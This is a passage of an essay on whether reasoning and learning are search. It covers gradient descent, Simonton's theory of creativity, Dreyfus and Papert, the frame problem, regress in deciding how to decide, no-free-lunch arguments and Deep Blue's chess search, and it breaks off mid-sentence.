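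The slope of the error is 2(*w* − 3), which is −6 at the start. A negative slope means the error falls as *w* rises. With a step size of 0.1, the program subtracts a tenth of the slope from *w*, so *w* becomes 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so *w* next becomes 1.08. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, and after twenty steps *w* is about 2.97.

By contrast, a program that learns by trial and selection tosses a coin to decide whether to add 0.6 to *w* or subtract it, then restores the old value if the error has grown.

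| Step | *w* by gradient descent | Error | Mutated candidate | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 5.76 | −0.6 | 12.96 | Rejected |
| 2 | 1.08 | 3.69 | 0.6 | 5.76 | Kept |
| 3 | 1.46 | 2.36 | 1.2 | 3.24 | Kept |
| 4 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 0.6 | 5.76 | Rejected |
| 5 | 2.02 | 0.97 | 1.8 | 1.44 | Kept |

The mutating program needs five successful changes to reach 3, which takes ten tries on average because half of its coin tosses point the wrong way. Gradient descent has no way of rejecting a value, so it keeps each one it computes even if the error rises. For example, with a step size of 1.1, which is too large, *w* goes from 0 to 6.6 and then to −1.32, while the error rises from 9 to 12.96 and then to 18.66. The mutating program would have rejected 6.6 because it increases the error.

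Campbell excluded this kind of process from blind variation because each step uses the direction of the previous error. He expected to find a blind search at another level, but there isn't one here, because the program can calculate the slope from the formula for the error without trying any values near *w*. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, agrees about procedures of this general type, writing that the values don't count as independent blind variations when each new one directly improves on the error of the last.

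Training a real network usually involves some trial and error as well. Engineers may try several step sizes and keep the one that works best. They also normally start with random weights, but this is variation without selection unless somebody compares several starts and keeps one. Gradient descent would still be a search in Newell and Simon's broad sense, with a branching factor of one, like the pupil's steps in solving an equation, but it is learning without search under the narrower definition, which requires at least one rejected candidate.

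### Whether the claim can still be false

Dennett has a reply to both counterexamples. The number 3 came from the error that the program had to reduce, not from its general method for changing weights, and in real training that error depends on examples from outside the program. The program also responded selectively, by raising *w* rather than lowering it. Similarly, Pavlov's dog heard many noises in the laboratory, but only the bell came to make it salivate. If a selective response to chance input counts as selection, association and gradient descent both satisfy step 6 of the information argument.

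This reply gives up a distinction that shoemaking illustrates. A shoemaker can bring a customer one pair of shoes after another until a pair fits, or she can take a plaster cast of his foot and build a shoe around it. Both methods produce a shoe that fits, and both use the shape of the foot as outside information, but only trying on several pairs involves rejecting any. Godfrey-Smith recalls an older vocabulary in which processes like taking a cast are "instructive" and processes like trying on shoes are "selective". The wide sense of selection covers both, since the plaster takes the shape of this foot and not of any other.

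Biologists once disagreed about this difference. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed that an antibody gets its shape by folding around the foreign substance it will attack, as plaster sets around a foot. In 1957 Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed that the body already contains cells that together make many different antibodies, and that a foreign substance makes the matching cells multiply. Later experiments supported Burnet. If "selection" had also covered Pauling's mechanism, biologists could not have used the word to state what those experiments found.

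Dennett himself criticized behaviourists for a similar move. In *Brainstorms*, he describes how, when animals learned something without any visible reward, some behaviourists posited a curiosity drive and said that satisfying it was the reward. When somebody did something intelligent and new, they assumed that she must have been rewarded for something similar in the past. They had no evidence for these rewards except that the law of effect required them.

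In its wide sense, the claim cannot be false, given what we mean by learning. A counterexample would be a learner that improved through something its old design had not fixed, without responding selectively to it, and we would call that luck, not learning. The wide claim can still be useful, because it rules out theories that put knowledge into a learner without explaining how it got there. But it is also true of Alice and her door code, so it gives no reason to think that a learner tries and rejects candidates.

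### Simonton's measure of sightedness

Psychologists have had the same dispute about creative ideas. Simonton tried to settle it by replacing Campbell's word "blind" with a measurement. He describes an idea by three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *p* is the initial probability that the person will produce the idea. It is 1 if the idea comes to her at once.
- *u* is how useful the idea turns out to be.
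- *v* is how well she knew its usefulness in advance.

An idea is creative if it is original, useful and surprising, and sighted if it is obvious, useful and known to be so:

creativity *c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

sightedness *s* = *p* × *u* × *v*

Suppose an unlikely idea (*p* = 0.1) turns out to be very useful (*u* = 0.9), and the person had a reasonable hunch that it would be (*v* = 0.5). Then *c* = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 and *s* = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045.

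| Idea | *p* | *u* | *v* | Creativity | Sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the standard formula for a quadratic equation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A fairly likely idea with a reasonable hunch | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An unlikely idea with a reasonable hunch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| A useful discovery by complete accident | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The idea in the second row is partly guided and partly blind, which answers critics who treat blindness as all or nothing. But the measure makes creativity incompatible with high sightedness by definition. Simonton considered the objection that this makes the theory a tautology, like "bachelors are unmarried." He replied that a graph of creativity against sightedness has an interesting shape, because very sighted ideas are never creative, whereas blind ones range from worthless to brilliant.

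This shape also follows from the formulas. Whatever values the three numbers take, √*c* + √*s* can't exceed 1. So an idea with a sightedness of 0.81 can't have a creativity above 0.01, and no study of artists or scientists could find an exception. The formulas show what Simonton means when he claims that creativity is blind, but they aren't evidence for the claim.

Simonton's predictions about behaviour are better evidence. If creative people don't know in advance which ideas will work, they should produce many that fail, and the quality of their ideas shouldn't rise steadily from one attempt to the next. They should also sometimes return to an idea they had put aside. He accepts that the theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try.

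### Gabora's objection and Picasso's sketches

The best-known test case is Picasso's painting *Guernica*, for which 45 numbered and dated sketches survive. Simonton separated the sketches into 79 images and asked people to arrange them by how close they seemed to the finished painting. Their arrangements largely agreed and showed that Picasso had not moved steadily toward the final version. For example, he sketched a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder but did not use the image.

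Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, disputes this interpretation. Picasso may have been moving from one part of the painting to another, which would look like backtracking in a single list of sketches. Drawing the mother on the ladder may also have taught him something he used later, even though he dropped the ladder, so an unused sketch is not necessarily a failed trial.

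Gabora's main objection is that knowledge and memory steer creative people, so that they produce a few promising ideas instead of a great many blind ones. Natural selection can explain why black moths become common on dark trees because mutations aren't directed toward producing black moths. If they were, that direction would explain the change, and selection would explain little. As an example of how memory steers ideas, she describes a designer who can't think of a new kind of chair, then goes home and throws beanbags to his baby. When he looks at his drawings again the next day, he realizes that a large beanbag could fit a whole body, as a small one fits a hand.

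Campbell and Dennett would ask how the designer's memory came to be so helpful, and would expect the answer to include earlier trials. They may be right, but they would be conceding that he didn't have to try many chairs on the day he had the idea.

Gabora also points out that each sketch changed Picasso's conception of the painting, so he never judged two sketches by quite the same standard, whereas members of one generation in natural selection face roughly the same conditions. This is a good reason not to treat the sketches as a generation of moths, but it doesn't show that Picasso wasn't searching. Someone looking for a flat may realize while viewing the first one that she cares about daylight, and reject it because it is dark. Her standard has changed, but she has still rejected one candidate and gone on to another. Gabora prefers to describe creativity as honing, in which a vague idea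 becomes definite as the person's understanding of the task changes. Honing may or may not involve rejecting candidates.

By 2022 the two sides had moved closer, mainly because the theory had become more modest. Simonton regretted having called it Darwinian and having required blind ideas to be random, and he no longer did either. He also withdrew one of his own tests, the equal-odds rule, according to which the proportion of a person's works that succeed doesn't depend on how many she produces. Several studies had challenged the rule, and he now thought it had never followed from Campbell's theory, which is about single thoughts and not finished works. When Malthouse and colleagues found in 2022 that exposing people to randomness did not make them more creative, Simonton replied that the theory does not require randomness.

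Simonton expected acceptance of the theory to grow, and reported that his long disagreement with the psychologist Robert Weisberg, who emphasizes expertise, had narrowed. He also acknowledged that single cases such as *Guernica* can illustrate the theory but not confirm it, and called for a large, representative collection of well-documented creative episodes. Such a collection could show how often people produce and reject several ideas before reaching a good one. That question can't be answered from the formulas, and now that the stronger claims have been withdrawn, it is the main one that supporters and critics of the theory can still test.

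### Search now and search in the past

A locksmith who starts at 0000 and tries every setting in order will open a lock with the combination 4071 on her 4,072nd try. The next day she remembers the number and opens the lock at once without searching, although she found the number by searching.

The statement that reasoning is search may mean that people try and reject candidates while they reason, or that earlier trials gave them the ability to reason as they do. Campbell's and Dennett's arguments mainly support the second claim. A bird can build a good nest without first comparing designs, because natural selection eliminated birds that built bad ones. Similarly, neural networks trained on the output of a search can choose a move without searching.

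The claim about the past could mean two things. One is that past selection built the mechanisms animals learn with. This is plausible, and Godfrey-Smith accepts it. The other is that a past search discovered everything animals learn, which doesn't follow from the first. Natural selection gave Pavlov's dogs the ability to associate events, but they had to learn from experience that a particular laboratory bell came before food.

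Even the origin of the first mechanisms is open to dispute. Gabora cites the biologist Carl Woese and his colleagues, who argue that the earliest cells improved by sharing components before natural selection acted on separate lineages. If so, some adaptation did not come from Darwinian evolution as biologists usually describe it. But cells that shared components may still have kept the useful ones and lost the others, which would be enough for Dennett's argument.

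If the search claim is only about the past, it gives little support to the same-kind claim. Natural selection produced birds' wings as well as brains, but nobody concludes that flying is a kind of search, or that a wing does the same kind of thing as a chess program. To compare a person's reasoning with a program's search, we need to know what the person does while reasoning. One way to find out is to add possibilities and see whether the person needs more tries, as in the example of the locksmith's two days. Adding a fifth dial makes the locksmith's search up to ten times as long, but she still needs only one try once she remembers the combination.

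## Who decides where to search

The locksmith knows what to try because the dials on the lock fix the candidates. Most problems have nothing like the dials, so someone trying to win a chess game or repair a car has to pick a few things worth trying out of a huge number, and can pick well or badly. If picking well takes intelligence, a theory that explains intelligence as search leaves some of it unexplained. If the picking is itself a search, something has to decide where to direct that search, and the regress starts again.

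### Zeroing in and counting out

Hubert Dreyfus turned this regress against artificial intelligence while teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) re-examined a transcript that Newell and Simon had quoted as evidence of heuristic search. In the transcript, a chess player thinking aloud notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, then works out how to exploit this. If he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can give check with his queen and capture the rook. Dreyfus called this second stage "counting out" and agreed that it is search. He called the first stage "zeroing in" and pointed out that the player doesn't report finding the rook by going through the pieces.

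Newell and Simon could answer that the player went through them unconsciously. Dreyfus thought this was impossible, because Newell and Simon had themselves estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions when they analyse a move. But those are positions the player reaches by imagining moves, and he can find an undefended piece on the board as it stands. His opponent has at most 16 pieces, each with at most 15 possible defenders, so 240 simple tests are enough to find every undefended piece. Brains may not run such tests, but the limit on imagined positions doesn't rule them out.

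Dreyfus also posed a dilemma. If unconscious counting out is fast and accurate, why does the player stop at the rook and continue slowly and consciously, instead of waiting for the best move to come to mind? If it is inaccurate, what does he gain by doing the same thing consciously? One answer is that the first process is quick and rough and the second is slow and careful, as when an employer skims 200 applications and interviews five people. This answer concedes that finding the rook and working out how to win it are different processes, which is most of what Dreyfus wanted to establish about chess.

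For his own account, Dreyfus borrowed William James's idea of the fringes of consciousness. When a clock stops, people notice that it had been ticking, so they must have been dimly aware of the sound before. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the chessboard similarly make one area look promising or dangerous, even though the player never considers them one at a time. Many chess players would recognize this experience, but the account doesn't explain how the cues draw the player's attention to the weak rook rather than a harmless pawn.

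### A regress of planning programs

Dreyfus found the same gap in Newell and Simon's programs. Working with Shaw, Newell and Simon had added a planning method to a program that solved logic problems. They classed eight of its 12 operations as "essential" because they change an expression a lot, such as turning "P or P" into "P". The other four, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P", were "inessential". The program first solved a simplified problem that left out the inessential differences, then filled in the details. Dreyfus objected that people had drawn this distinction before the program started, and that drawing it was what took insight.

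A second program that plans how to solve problems might separate the first program's essential operations from its inessential ones, but it has essential and inessential operations of its own. Unless a programmer separates those too, a third program must plan for the second, and so on.

With a well-defined problem, a program can in principle skip the planning and try every possibility. Dreyfus argued that everyday problems don't allow this. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have recently fought with the owner. Such facts occasionally decide a race, and nobody can list them all. A machine that examined every fact that might matter would never place its bet, and one that left some out would sometimes lose where an intelligent person would have won.

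Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), restated the regress in terms of rules. "Ignore what the jockey had for breakfast" is a good rule unless the breakfast made him ill. A second rule for recognizing the exceptions will have exceptions too, much as each of Wittgenstein's interpretations needed another. The University of Houston course notes *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) give a simpler case. A rule for recognizing plants refers to leaves and bark, so it needs rules for recognizing those, which refer to shapes and colours. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart recall in a joint article that Leibniz avoided such a regress by assuming that every complex concept consists of ultimately simple ones.

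A computer's series of rules does end. The processor that concluded the streets were wet applied its last rule without consulting another. Dreyfus accepted this but objected that the series ends in the wrong place, with elements that have the same importance in every situation, whereas a fact's importance to a person depends on her situation.

### Skill as a stopping point

According to Dreyfus, people escape the regress because they have needs, bodies and habits and are already in the middle of doing something, so they don't have to begin with neutral facts and work out which ones matter. Even their goals may be vague at first. Somebody uncomfortable in a stuffy room may fidget, take off her jumper and open a window before she realizes that she wanted air, so she could not have told a program beforehand to look for it.

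In his later work Dreyfus drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and described such behaviour as skilled coping. A learner driver may go through a rule about mirrors and signals, but an experienced driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes without first choosing it from a list of things in view. For Dreyfus, as for Ryle, the series of rules ends in what she has learned to do.

This is a plausible account of where deliberation ends, but it doesn't explain how a driver's brain makes her respond to the ball and not to the colour of the nearest hedge. Dreyfus didn't deny that there is an explanation. He regarded the brain as some kind of information-processing device, and claimed only that digital computers work too differently to match it.

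### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, responded furiously in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus, his colleague, of two recurring mistakes. The first was expecting machines to do what no person can. People at the races also overlook allergies and quarrels, so a machine that sometimes misses the decisive fact shares a human weakness. The second was concluding that no procedure for a task could exist because Dreyfus couldn't think of one.

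Dreyfus argued that a word's meaning depends on its context, but that the context consists of other words, so a program would have to work out what all the words mean before it could work out what any of them means. Papert answered that, by the same reasoning, nobody could solve the equations *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99, since each unknown depends on the other. But adding the equations gives 2*x* = 200, so *x* is 100 and *y* is 1.

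Dreyfus had found a similar circle in chess, where a good definition of "danger" must mention forced mates and a definition of a forced mate must mention danger. Papert replied that programmers routinely use definitions that refer to themselves. For example, one can define the factorial of 0 as 1, and the factorial of any larger whole number *n* as *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1. The factorial of 3 is then 3 times that of 2, which is 2 times that of 1, which is 1 times that of 0, so it equals 6. Each step applies the definition to a smaller number, so the process stops at 0. A definition of "danger" could work similarly if each step applied it to a position one move further on and the program stopped at a fixed depth.

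Papert also complained that Dreyfus imagined computers searching long lists one item at a time. Programmers had already invented hash-coding, in which the program calculates from an item where to look for it. Suppose a cabinet has 100 drawers. To file facts about horses, the program adds up the letters' positions in the alphabet, keeping only the last two digits if the sum is 100 or more. "Horse" gives 8 + 15 + 18 + 19 + 5 = 65, so the facts go in drawer 65. If the cabinet holds 10,000 facts, spread evenly, the program has to look through only about 100 of them. It has decided where to search without any intelligence or earlier search. But this works only if the program already has the word to look up, because the spelling of "horse" doesn't lead to the drawer for "goldenrod".

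Chess programs used what Papert called a plausible move generator, which picked out the legal moves worth examining further. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play against one written by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

The game showed that a fixed procedure can zero in well enough to beat an amateur. It left open where good procedures come from, because Greenblatt, not his program, had decided what makes a move plausible. The same question remained about the designer of the card-sorting office.

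Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* criticizes the renewed habit of citing Dreyfus as a prophet. His forecasts don't justify that reputation, though his question about how a thinker picks out what matters has held up better. He thought digital computers were close to their limit in chess and translation. He also quoted the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's claim that no imaginable program could tell that "pen" means a playpen in "the box was in the pen," which language models now do routinely.

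### A robot, a battery and a bomb

Programmers met that question in practice as the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. Dennett's 1984 paper *Cognitive Wheels* explains it with a story about robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon, in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room, and the bomb, which is also on the wagon, comes with it. The robot knew the bomb was on the wagon but had not worked out that moving the wagon would move the bomb too.

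The designers therefore build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off after the robot has proved that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, while it is starting to work out how often the wheels will turn. A third robot can tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones. Its bomb also explodes while it sits outside the door, adding thousands of irrelevant effects to a list of things to ignore.

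Suppose the plan has 10,000 possible consequences and a robot needs a hundredth of a second to examine each, so examining them all takes 100 seconds. If the bomb goes off after a minute, labelling the consequences as relevant or irrelevant doesn't help, because the robot has to examine each one to label it.

McCarthy and Hayes had a narrower problem in mind. Programmers who described actions in formal logic had to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. Moving a block, picking it up and handing it to somebody all leave its colour the same, but each of these facts needed its own axiom. With 20 kinds of action and 50 properties, there could be 1,000 axioms, nearly all of them about properties that don't change. A general axiom such as "whatever is blue stays blue" would save space, but it is false if the robot can paint. The programmer can instead tell the program to assume that an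 action changes only what its description mentions. The first robot made this assumption, so it expected the bomb to stay in the room.

In 1991 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a method that needs fewer axioms, only one for each property. For example, the bomb is in the room after an action if the action brought it in, or if it was there before and the action didn't take it out. But a programmer still has to specify which actions take the bomb out, and the robot still has to find the axiom about the bomb among the others.

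Dennett was mainly interested in this wider problem. A robot has to ignore nearly everything it knows, and it can't decide what to ignore by considering everything. He cites Marvin Minsky's observation that adding axioms about relevance to a purely logical system makes the problem worse. Each new axiom allows the system to prove more, and none can stop it from proving what it could already prove.

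Designers could make the robot check what is resting on anything it plans to move. It would then find the bomb almost at once, but it would still fail if one of the wagon's wheels were holding down a switch. They could add a check for switches, and then one for strings. Dennett warns that such systems do well while the world fits the assumptions built into them, but carry on senselessly, like insects, when it doesn't.

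He thought that many of Dreyfus's complaints were really about the frame problem, but he refused to count it against artificial intelligence. He called it "everyone's problem" because people face it when they make a midnight snack. Someone who carries a plate of turkey to the table relies on the turkey moving with the plate. She doesn't notice using this knowledge, but she would be surprised if the turkey stayed behind. Researchers who had to build a snack-maker from nothing discovered how much she must know and how quickly she must find what she needs. Calling her skilled doesn't explain how she does this.

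Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes Dreyfus's answer, which is that the problem comes partly from assuming that inner representations guide intelligent behaviour. If the snack-maker responds directly to the kitchen, she has no list of stored facts to search, but something in her must still make her respond to the plate in her hand and not to the pattern on the wallpaper.

Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars give another answer, reported in the Conscious Entities blog post *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010). They point out that the original frame problem arose in systems that could draw conclusions only by formal logic. In their alternative, many specialized processes run at once and compete, and the winner sends its message to all the others. A process that deals with explosives could react to the bomb while no process considers the walls. No part of the system has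 to choose the relevant process, but that process wins only if it reacts more strongly than its rivals. Evolution, experience or a designer must therefore have set how strongly each process reacts.

### Deciding how long to think

The robots also ran out of time because they had no instruction about when to stop thinking. Lin presents this problem as a regress in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*. Anyone who makes a decision uses some method to make it, and can ask whether that method was the right one. She may wonder whether she has considered enough alternatives, and then how to decide whether she has.

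Suppose a woman has found a flat and is deciding whether to view another. A viewing takes time and effort worth 0.1 to her, and has a 30% chance of revealing a flat that is better by 0.6. Its net value is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.08, so she should go. But if this calculation also takes time and effort worth 0.1 to her, she can expect to end up 0.02 worse off than if she had taken the first flat immediately. She would have done better to go to the viewing without calculating. She could have first checked whether the calculation was worth making, but that check would have taken time and effort too.

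Calculating can be worthwhile if it sometimes changes what she does. Suppose half of all viewings are like this one and the other half never reveal anything better. Suppose also that she can tell the two kinds apart by calculating, at a cost of *c*.

| Policy | Average result |
|---|---|
| Never view another flat | 0 |
| Always view another flat | ½ × 0.08 − ½ × 0.1 = −0.01 |
| Calculate, and go only if it pays | ½ × 0.08 − *c* = 0.04 − *c* |

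Calculating is the best policy if it costs less than 0.04. If a glance at the advertisement told her the same thing at a cost of 0.01, her average net gain would be 0.03.

In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this idea to programs. They treated each computation, such as examining one more position in a game tree, as an action that takes time but may lead the program to choose a better move. Working out the exact benefit could take longer than the computation itself, so the program uses a quick estimate, which can draw on statistics from earlier searches. It runs the computation with the highest estimated value after accounting for the time used, and makes its move when no computation seems worth the time. The regress stops after one level because the designers decided in advance that the estimates were worth making, so the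 program doesn't have to work that out.

A quick estimate of a computation's value can be wrong, for example if a program values each computation as if it had to act immediately afterwards. Suppose examining each of two clues lowers the payoff by 0.1. Together the clues raise it by 0.6 before those deductions, but neither helps alone. Examining both would give a net gain of 0.4, but the program values the first clue at −0.1 and stops. Considering pairs of clues would give a better estimate, but would take longer and could still miss a useful set of three.

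In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Barton Lipman (1991) investigated what happens if the regress doesn't stop. Economists often describe people with limited time or ability as choosing the best way to decide, given the time and effort that deciding takes. Lipman started from the objection that this only moves the assumption of perfect rationality up a level, and that adding another level moves it up again. He proved that the levels can continue past every finite number, into the transfinite, and that they then produce a single model of all the options as the person sees them, including every way of improving her view of them. Nothing she could wonder about lies outside the model, so she must choose what seems best to her.

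Lipman concluded that economists can describe limited people in this way without contradicting themselves. He didn't assume that anyone works through infinitely many levels, and the option that seems best to a person may still be bad. The sum 0.08 + 0.008 + 0.0008 + ... is exactly 4/45, although nobody could reach it by adding the terms one at a time. An endless series of second thoughts can determine an answer in a similar way. In *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, Trammell (2021) gives conditions under which this happens for people who are unsure how to choose, unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on.

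Real people stop much earlier, and Lin asks what makes this rational. He answers, roughly, that a person may act once thinking further about how to decide is no longer clearly better than acting. She can apply this test without reaching the top of the hierarchy, though she still needs some sense of what further thought would bring.

### No free lunch

Fixed estimates and competing processes both work only if something has tuned them well. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method is good enough to do without tuning for particular problems, if all possible problems count equally. According to their "no free lunch" theorem, any two methods that never try the same candidate twice do equally well on average across those problems.

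In the theorem, a problem is any assignment of values to a finite set of candidates. With two candidates, left and right, and two values, 0 and 1, there are four problems. One method tries the left candidate first, and the other tries the right one first.

| Left | Right | Left-first method finds a 1 at once | Right-first method finds a 1 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
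| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Each method finds a 1 on its first try in two of the four problems. The result of that try doesn't help with the next one, because if the left value is 1, the right value is 0 in one of the remaining problems and 1 in the other. In larger sets of candidates, too, the values already checked give no information about the rest.

The methods differ when some problems are more common than others. Suppose the third problem comes up 40% of the time, the second 10%, and the others 25% each. The left-first method finds a 1 immediately 65% of the time, and the right-first method 35%. A good method therefore needs a bias that fits the problems it will be used on.

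Learning from examples needs a bias for the same reason. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, repeats a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that the army trained to detect tanks in photographs of a forest. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect the weather. Sorting by tanks and sorting by weather both fitted the examples perfectly, but a person would have assumed that the task was to find the tanks.

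### The search for a search

The mathematician William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks studied where such biases come from. Dembski is an advocate of intelligent design, the view that a mind designed living things. Their paper *The Search for a Search* (2010) treats choosing a search method as a search itself, and argues that on average this choice takes at least as much searching as the chosen method saves.

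The locksmith's lock has 10,000 settings, and she may make one guess. Somebody offers her 1,000 slips of paper, each listing ten settings, with every setting on exactly one slip. If she has the right slip, her guess has a 1 in 10 chance of success. But if she draws a slip at random, she has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the right one, so her overall chance is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, the same as without the slips.

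More generally, if the available methods succeed with an average probability of *p*, at most a fraction *p*/*q* of them can succeed with probability *q* or better, because a larger fraction would raise the average above *p*. Choosing a method blindly and then using it is therefore no better than searching blindly from the start.

Dembski applies the argument to machines in *Artificial Intelligence's Homunculus Problem*. He imagines a library containing a program for every well-defined problem that researchers have solved. The library isn't intelligent, because somebody still has to pick the right program for each situation. A chess program, for instance, would make illegal moves in a game where knights moved like bishops and vice versa. Dembski calls the missing chooser AI's homunculus, and adds that making it another library would be useless, because that library would have its own homunculus.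 Like Dreyfus, he quotes Descartes, who wrote that reason is a universal instrument while a machine needs a special arrangement for every action.

Dembski says this is not a strict proof of impossibility. He relies on the claim that researchers had made no progress towards a general chooser, and he called machine translation a dud. That evidence is out of date, since a single language model can now translate, write programs and attempt problems that nobody had listed for it. His chess example was never difficult, because a program that reads each piece's moves from a table will still play legally after somebody swaps two rows, although it may evaluate positions less well.

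Critics of the mathematical argument reply that the world isn't an average over all possible problems. Suppose 100 posts stand in a row, each at a different height, rising to a single peak and then falling. Finding the highest by trying posts at random takes about 50 tries on average. A searcher can instead compare posts 50 and 51, keep the half with the higher post, and repeat, which finds the peak in at most seven comparisons. Of all the ways to arrange 100 different heights in a row, only about one in 10¹²⁸ has this shape. The theorem gives every arrangement equal weight, so nearly all of its average comes from rows with no useful pattern.

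The mathematician Olle Häggström made this objection to Dembski in 2007. Similar organisms usually do about equally well, so natural selection can improve them a little at a time. If their success had no pattern, changing one letter of an animal's DNA would be as dangerous as replacing all of it at random. Natural selection doesn't pick search methods blindly, as the locksmith did when she drew slips from a box.

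Evolution can therefore bias a search. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims straight for a while and then tumbles into a new direction. It tumbles less often when the food concentration is rising, so it drifts towards the food. This works because food spreads gradually through water, so a direction that has been good for the last second is usually good for the next. The bacterium does this without knowing why it works, because earlier bacteria that tumbled at the wrong times got less to eat. Campbell counted such inherited short cuts as knowledge from earlier trials.

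Dembski can answer that the critics have only moved the question from the search method to the world, since selection needs orderly surroundings and one can ask where that order came from. He is right that the theorem makes some order necessary. But order isn't intelligence, and food doesn't need a chooser to spread out in water. One can still ask why the laws of nature are orderly at all, but a psychologist doesn't have to answer that to explain how a player finds an undefended rook. Nor has anybody given a good reason to treat all possible worlds as equally likely, as the slips are in the locksmith's draw.

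### Where the choosing can stop

Dreyfus would say that the player sees the rook because he is skilled. This ends the series of reasons and rules that the player could give, but does not explain what the skill consists of. It could be a fixed estimate. Something like the 240 tests, with a weight for each kind of weakness, could direct his attention to the rook without any further choice. The estimate would not explain why its weights are good, but practice and natural selection could.

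These three proposals are therefore compatible. A player's skill could consist of quick estimates, adjusted over years of practice, in a brain that evolution had already biased towards some patterns. Dreyfus would object to the word "estimates", because it suggests separate facts with fixed weights. Only evidence about brains and behaviour can settle whether skill works that way.

Dembski ends the series with a mind, which explains less. He describes intelligence as a general ability to match the right method to the problem, but this leaves open how a mind does the matching. An answer that described the steps would be the kind of theory he thinks is missing, while saying only that "minds are good at it" would restate the ability without explaining it, as Molière's doctor did. Dennett made the same complaint about dualists, who avoid the frame problem only by not asking how people solve it.

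The regress also limits what defenders of the search claim can say. If every choice of where to search came from another search, no search could begin. At some point a thinker must go straight from the situation to a candidate without searching, as the hash-coding program goes from the word "horse" to drawer 65. The fewer candidates a thinker can examine, the better it must be at choosing them. A machine that can look at millions of chess positions may need only a crude way of choosing, while a person who looks at fewer than 100 needs a very good one.

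## Deep Blue and the argument over brute force

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in New York. It examined about 200 million positions a second, while Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put the human rate at two. Many commentators concluded that the machine had won by brute force, without understanding anything. Drew McDermott and Daniel Dennett both answered with the regress argument. They said that if intelligence always comes from parts that have none, then finding only unintelligent steps inside Deep Blue can't show that it differs in kind from Kasparov.

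### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue looked ahead, scored the positions it reached and worked backwards from those scores by minimax to choose a move, as Shannon had proposed in 1950. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), attribute its success to a special search chip, many levels of parallel processing, search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

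The alpha-beta algorithm saved much of the work. Suppose White can play A, B or C, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the resulting positions one at a time, and higher scores are better for White.

| White's move | Scores after Black's replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | Worth 3 |
| B | 1, skipped, skipped | Worth at most 1 |
| C | 6, 2, skipped | Worth at most 2 |

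Black will answer A with the reply that leaves White 3. The first reply to B leaves White only 1, and Black can always choose it, so B can't be better than A and the program skips the other two replies. It drops C after the second reply for the same reason. It has scored six positions instead of nine and picks the same move as a full search would.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. Suppose the full scores are 1, 8 and 9 for B and 6, 2 and 7 for C. A program that examined B, then C, then A would have to score all nine positions. If a program always examined the best moves first, alpha-beta would cut the branching factor to roughly its square root, from 35 to about 6. Good guesses about what to try first therefore help even a program that skips only moves that cannot affect its choice.

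A search to a fixed depth can also stop in the middle of an exchange. Shannon had warned that the score is meaningless at such a point. Deep Blue therefore followed some lines well beyond the normal depth. This can take little computation, because a player in check often has only two or three legal moves. In a 1999 article for The New York Review of Books, John Searle cited press accounts that the normal search went twelve levels deep and that some lines went as far as forty moves. He also reported IBM's claim that the evaluation function used about 8,000 factors. Circuits on the chips calculated the scores, so Deep Blue could use a detailed evaluation and still be fast.

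In the opening, Deep Blue often didn't search at all. If a position was in its opening book, which had a few thousand entries, it played a stored move. It also had statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games. A move earned a bonus of up to half a pawn if strong players had chosen it often, recently and with good results. If the bonus was unusually large, Deep Blue sometimes played the move without searching. In the second game of the 1997 match, its first nine moves came from the opening book and the next eight from these statistics, so it played 17 moves in a row without searching.

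### Speed and knowledge

IBM's publicity emphasized computing power. In their half of the 1997 article about the match, Simon and Munakata argued that better chess knowledge explained most of Deep Blue's improvement since Kasparov had beaten it in 1996. The machine had become twice as fast. But if each further ply, or move by one side, multiplies the work by *b*, twice the speed adds only

log 2 ÷ log *b*

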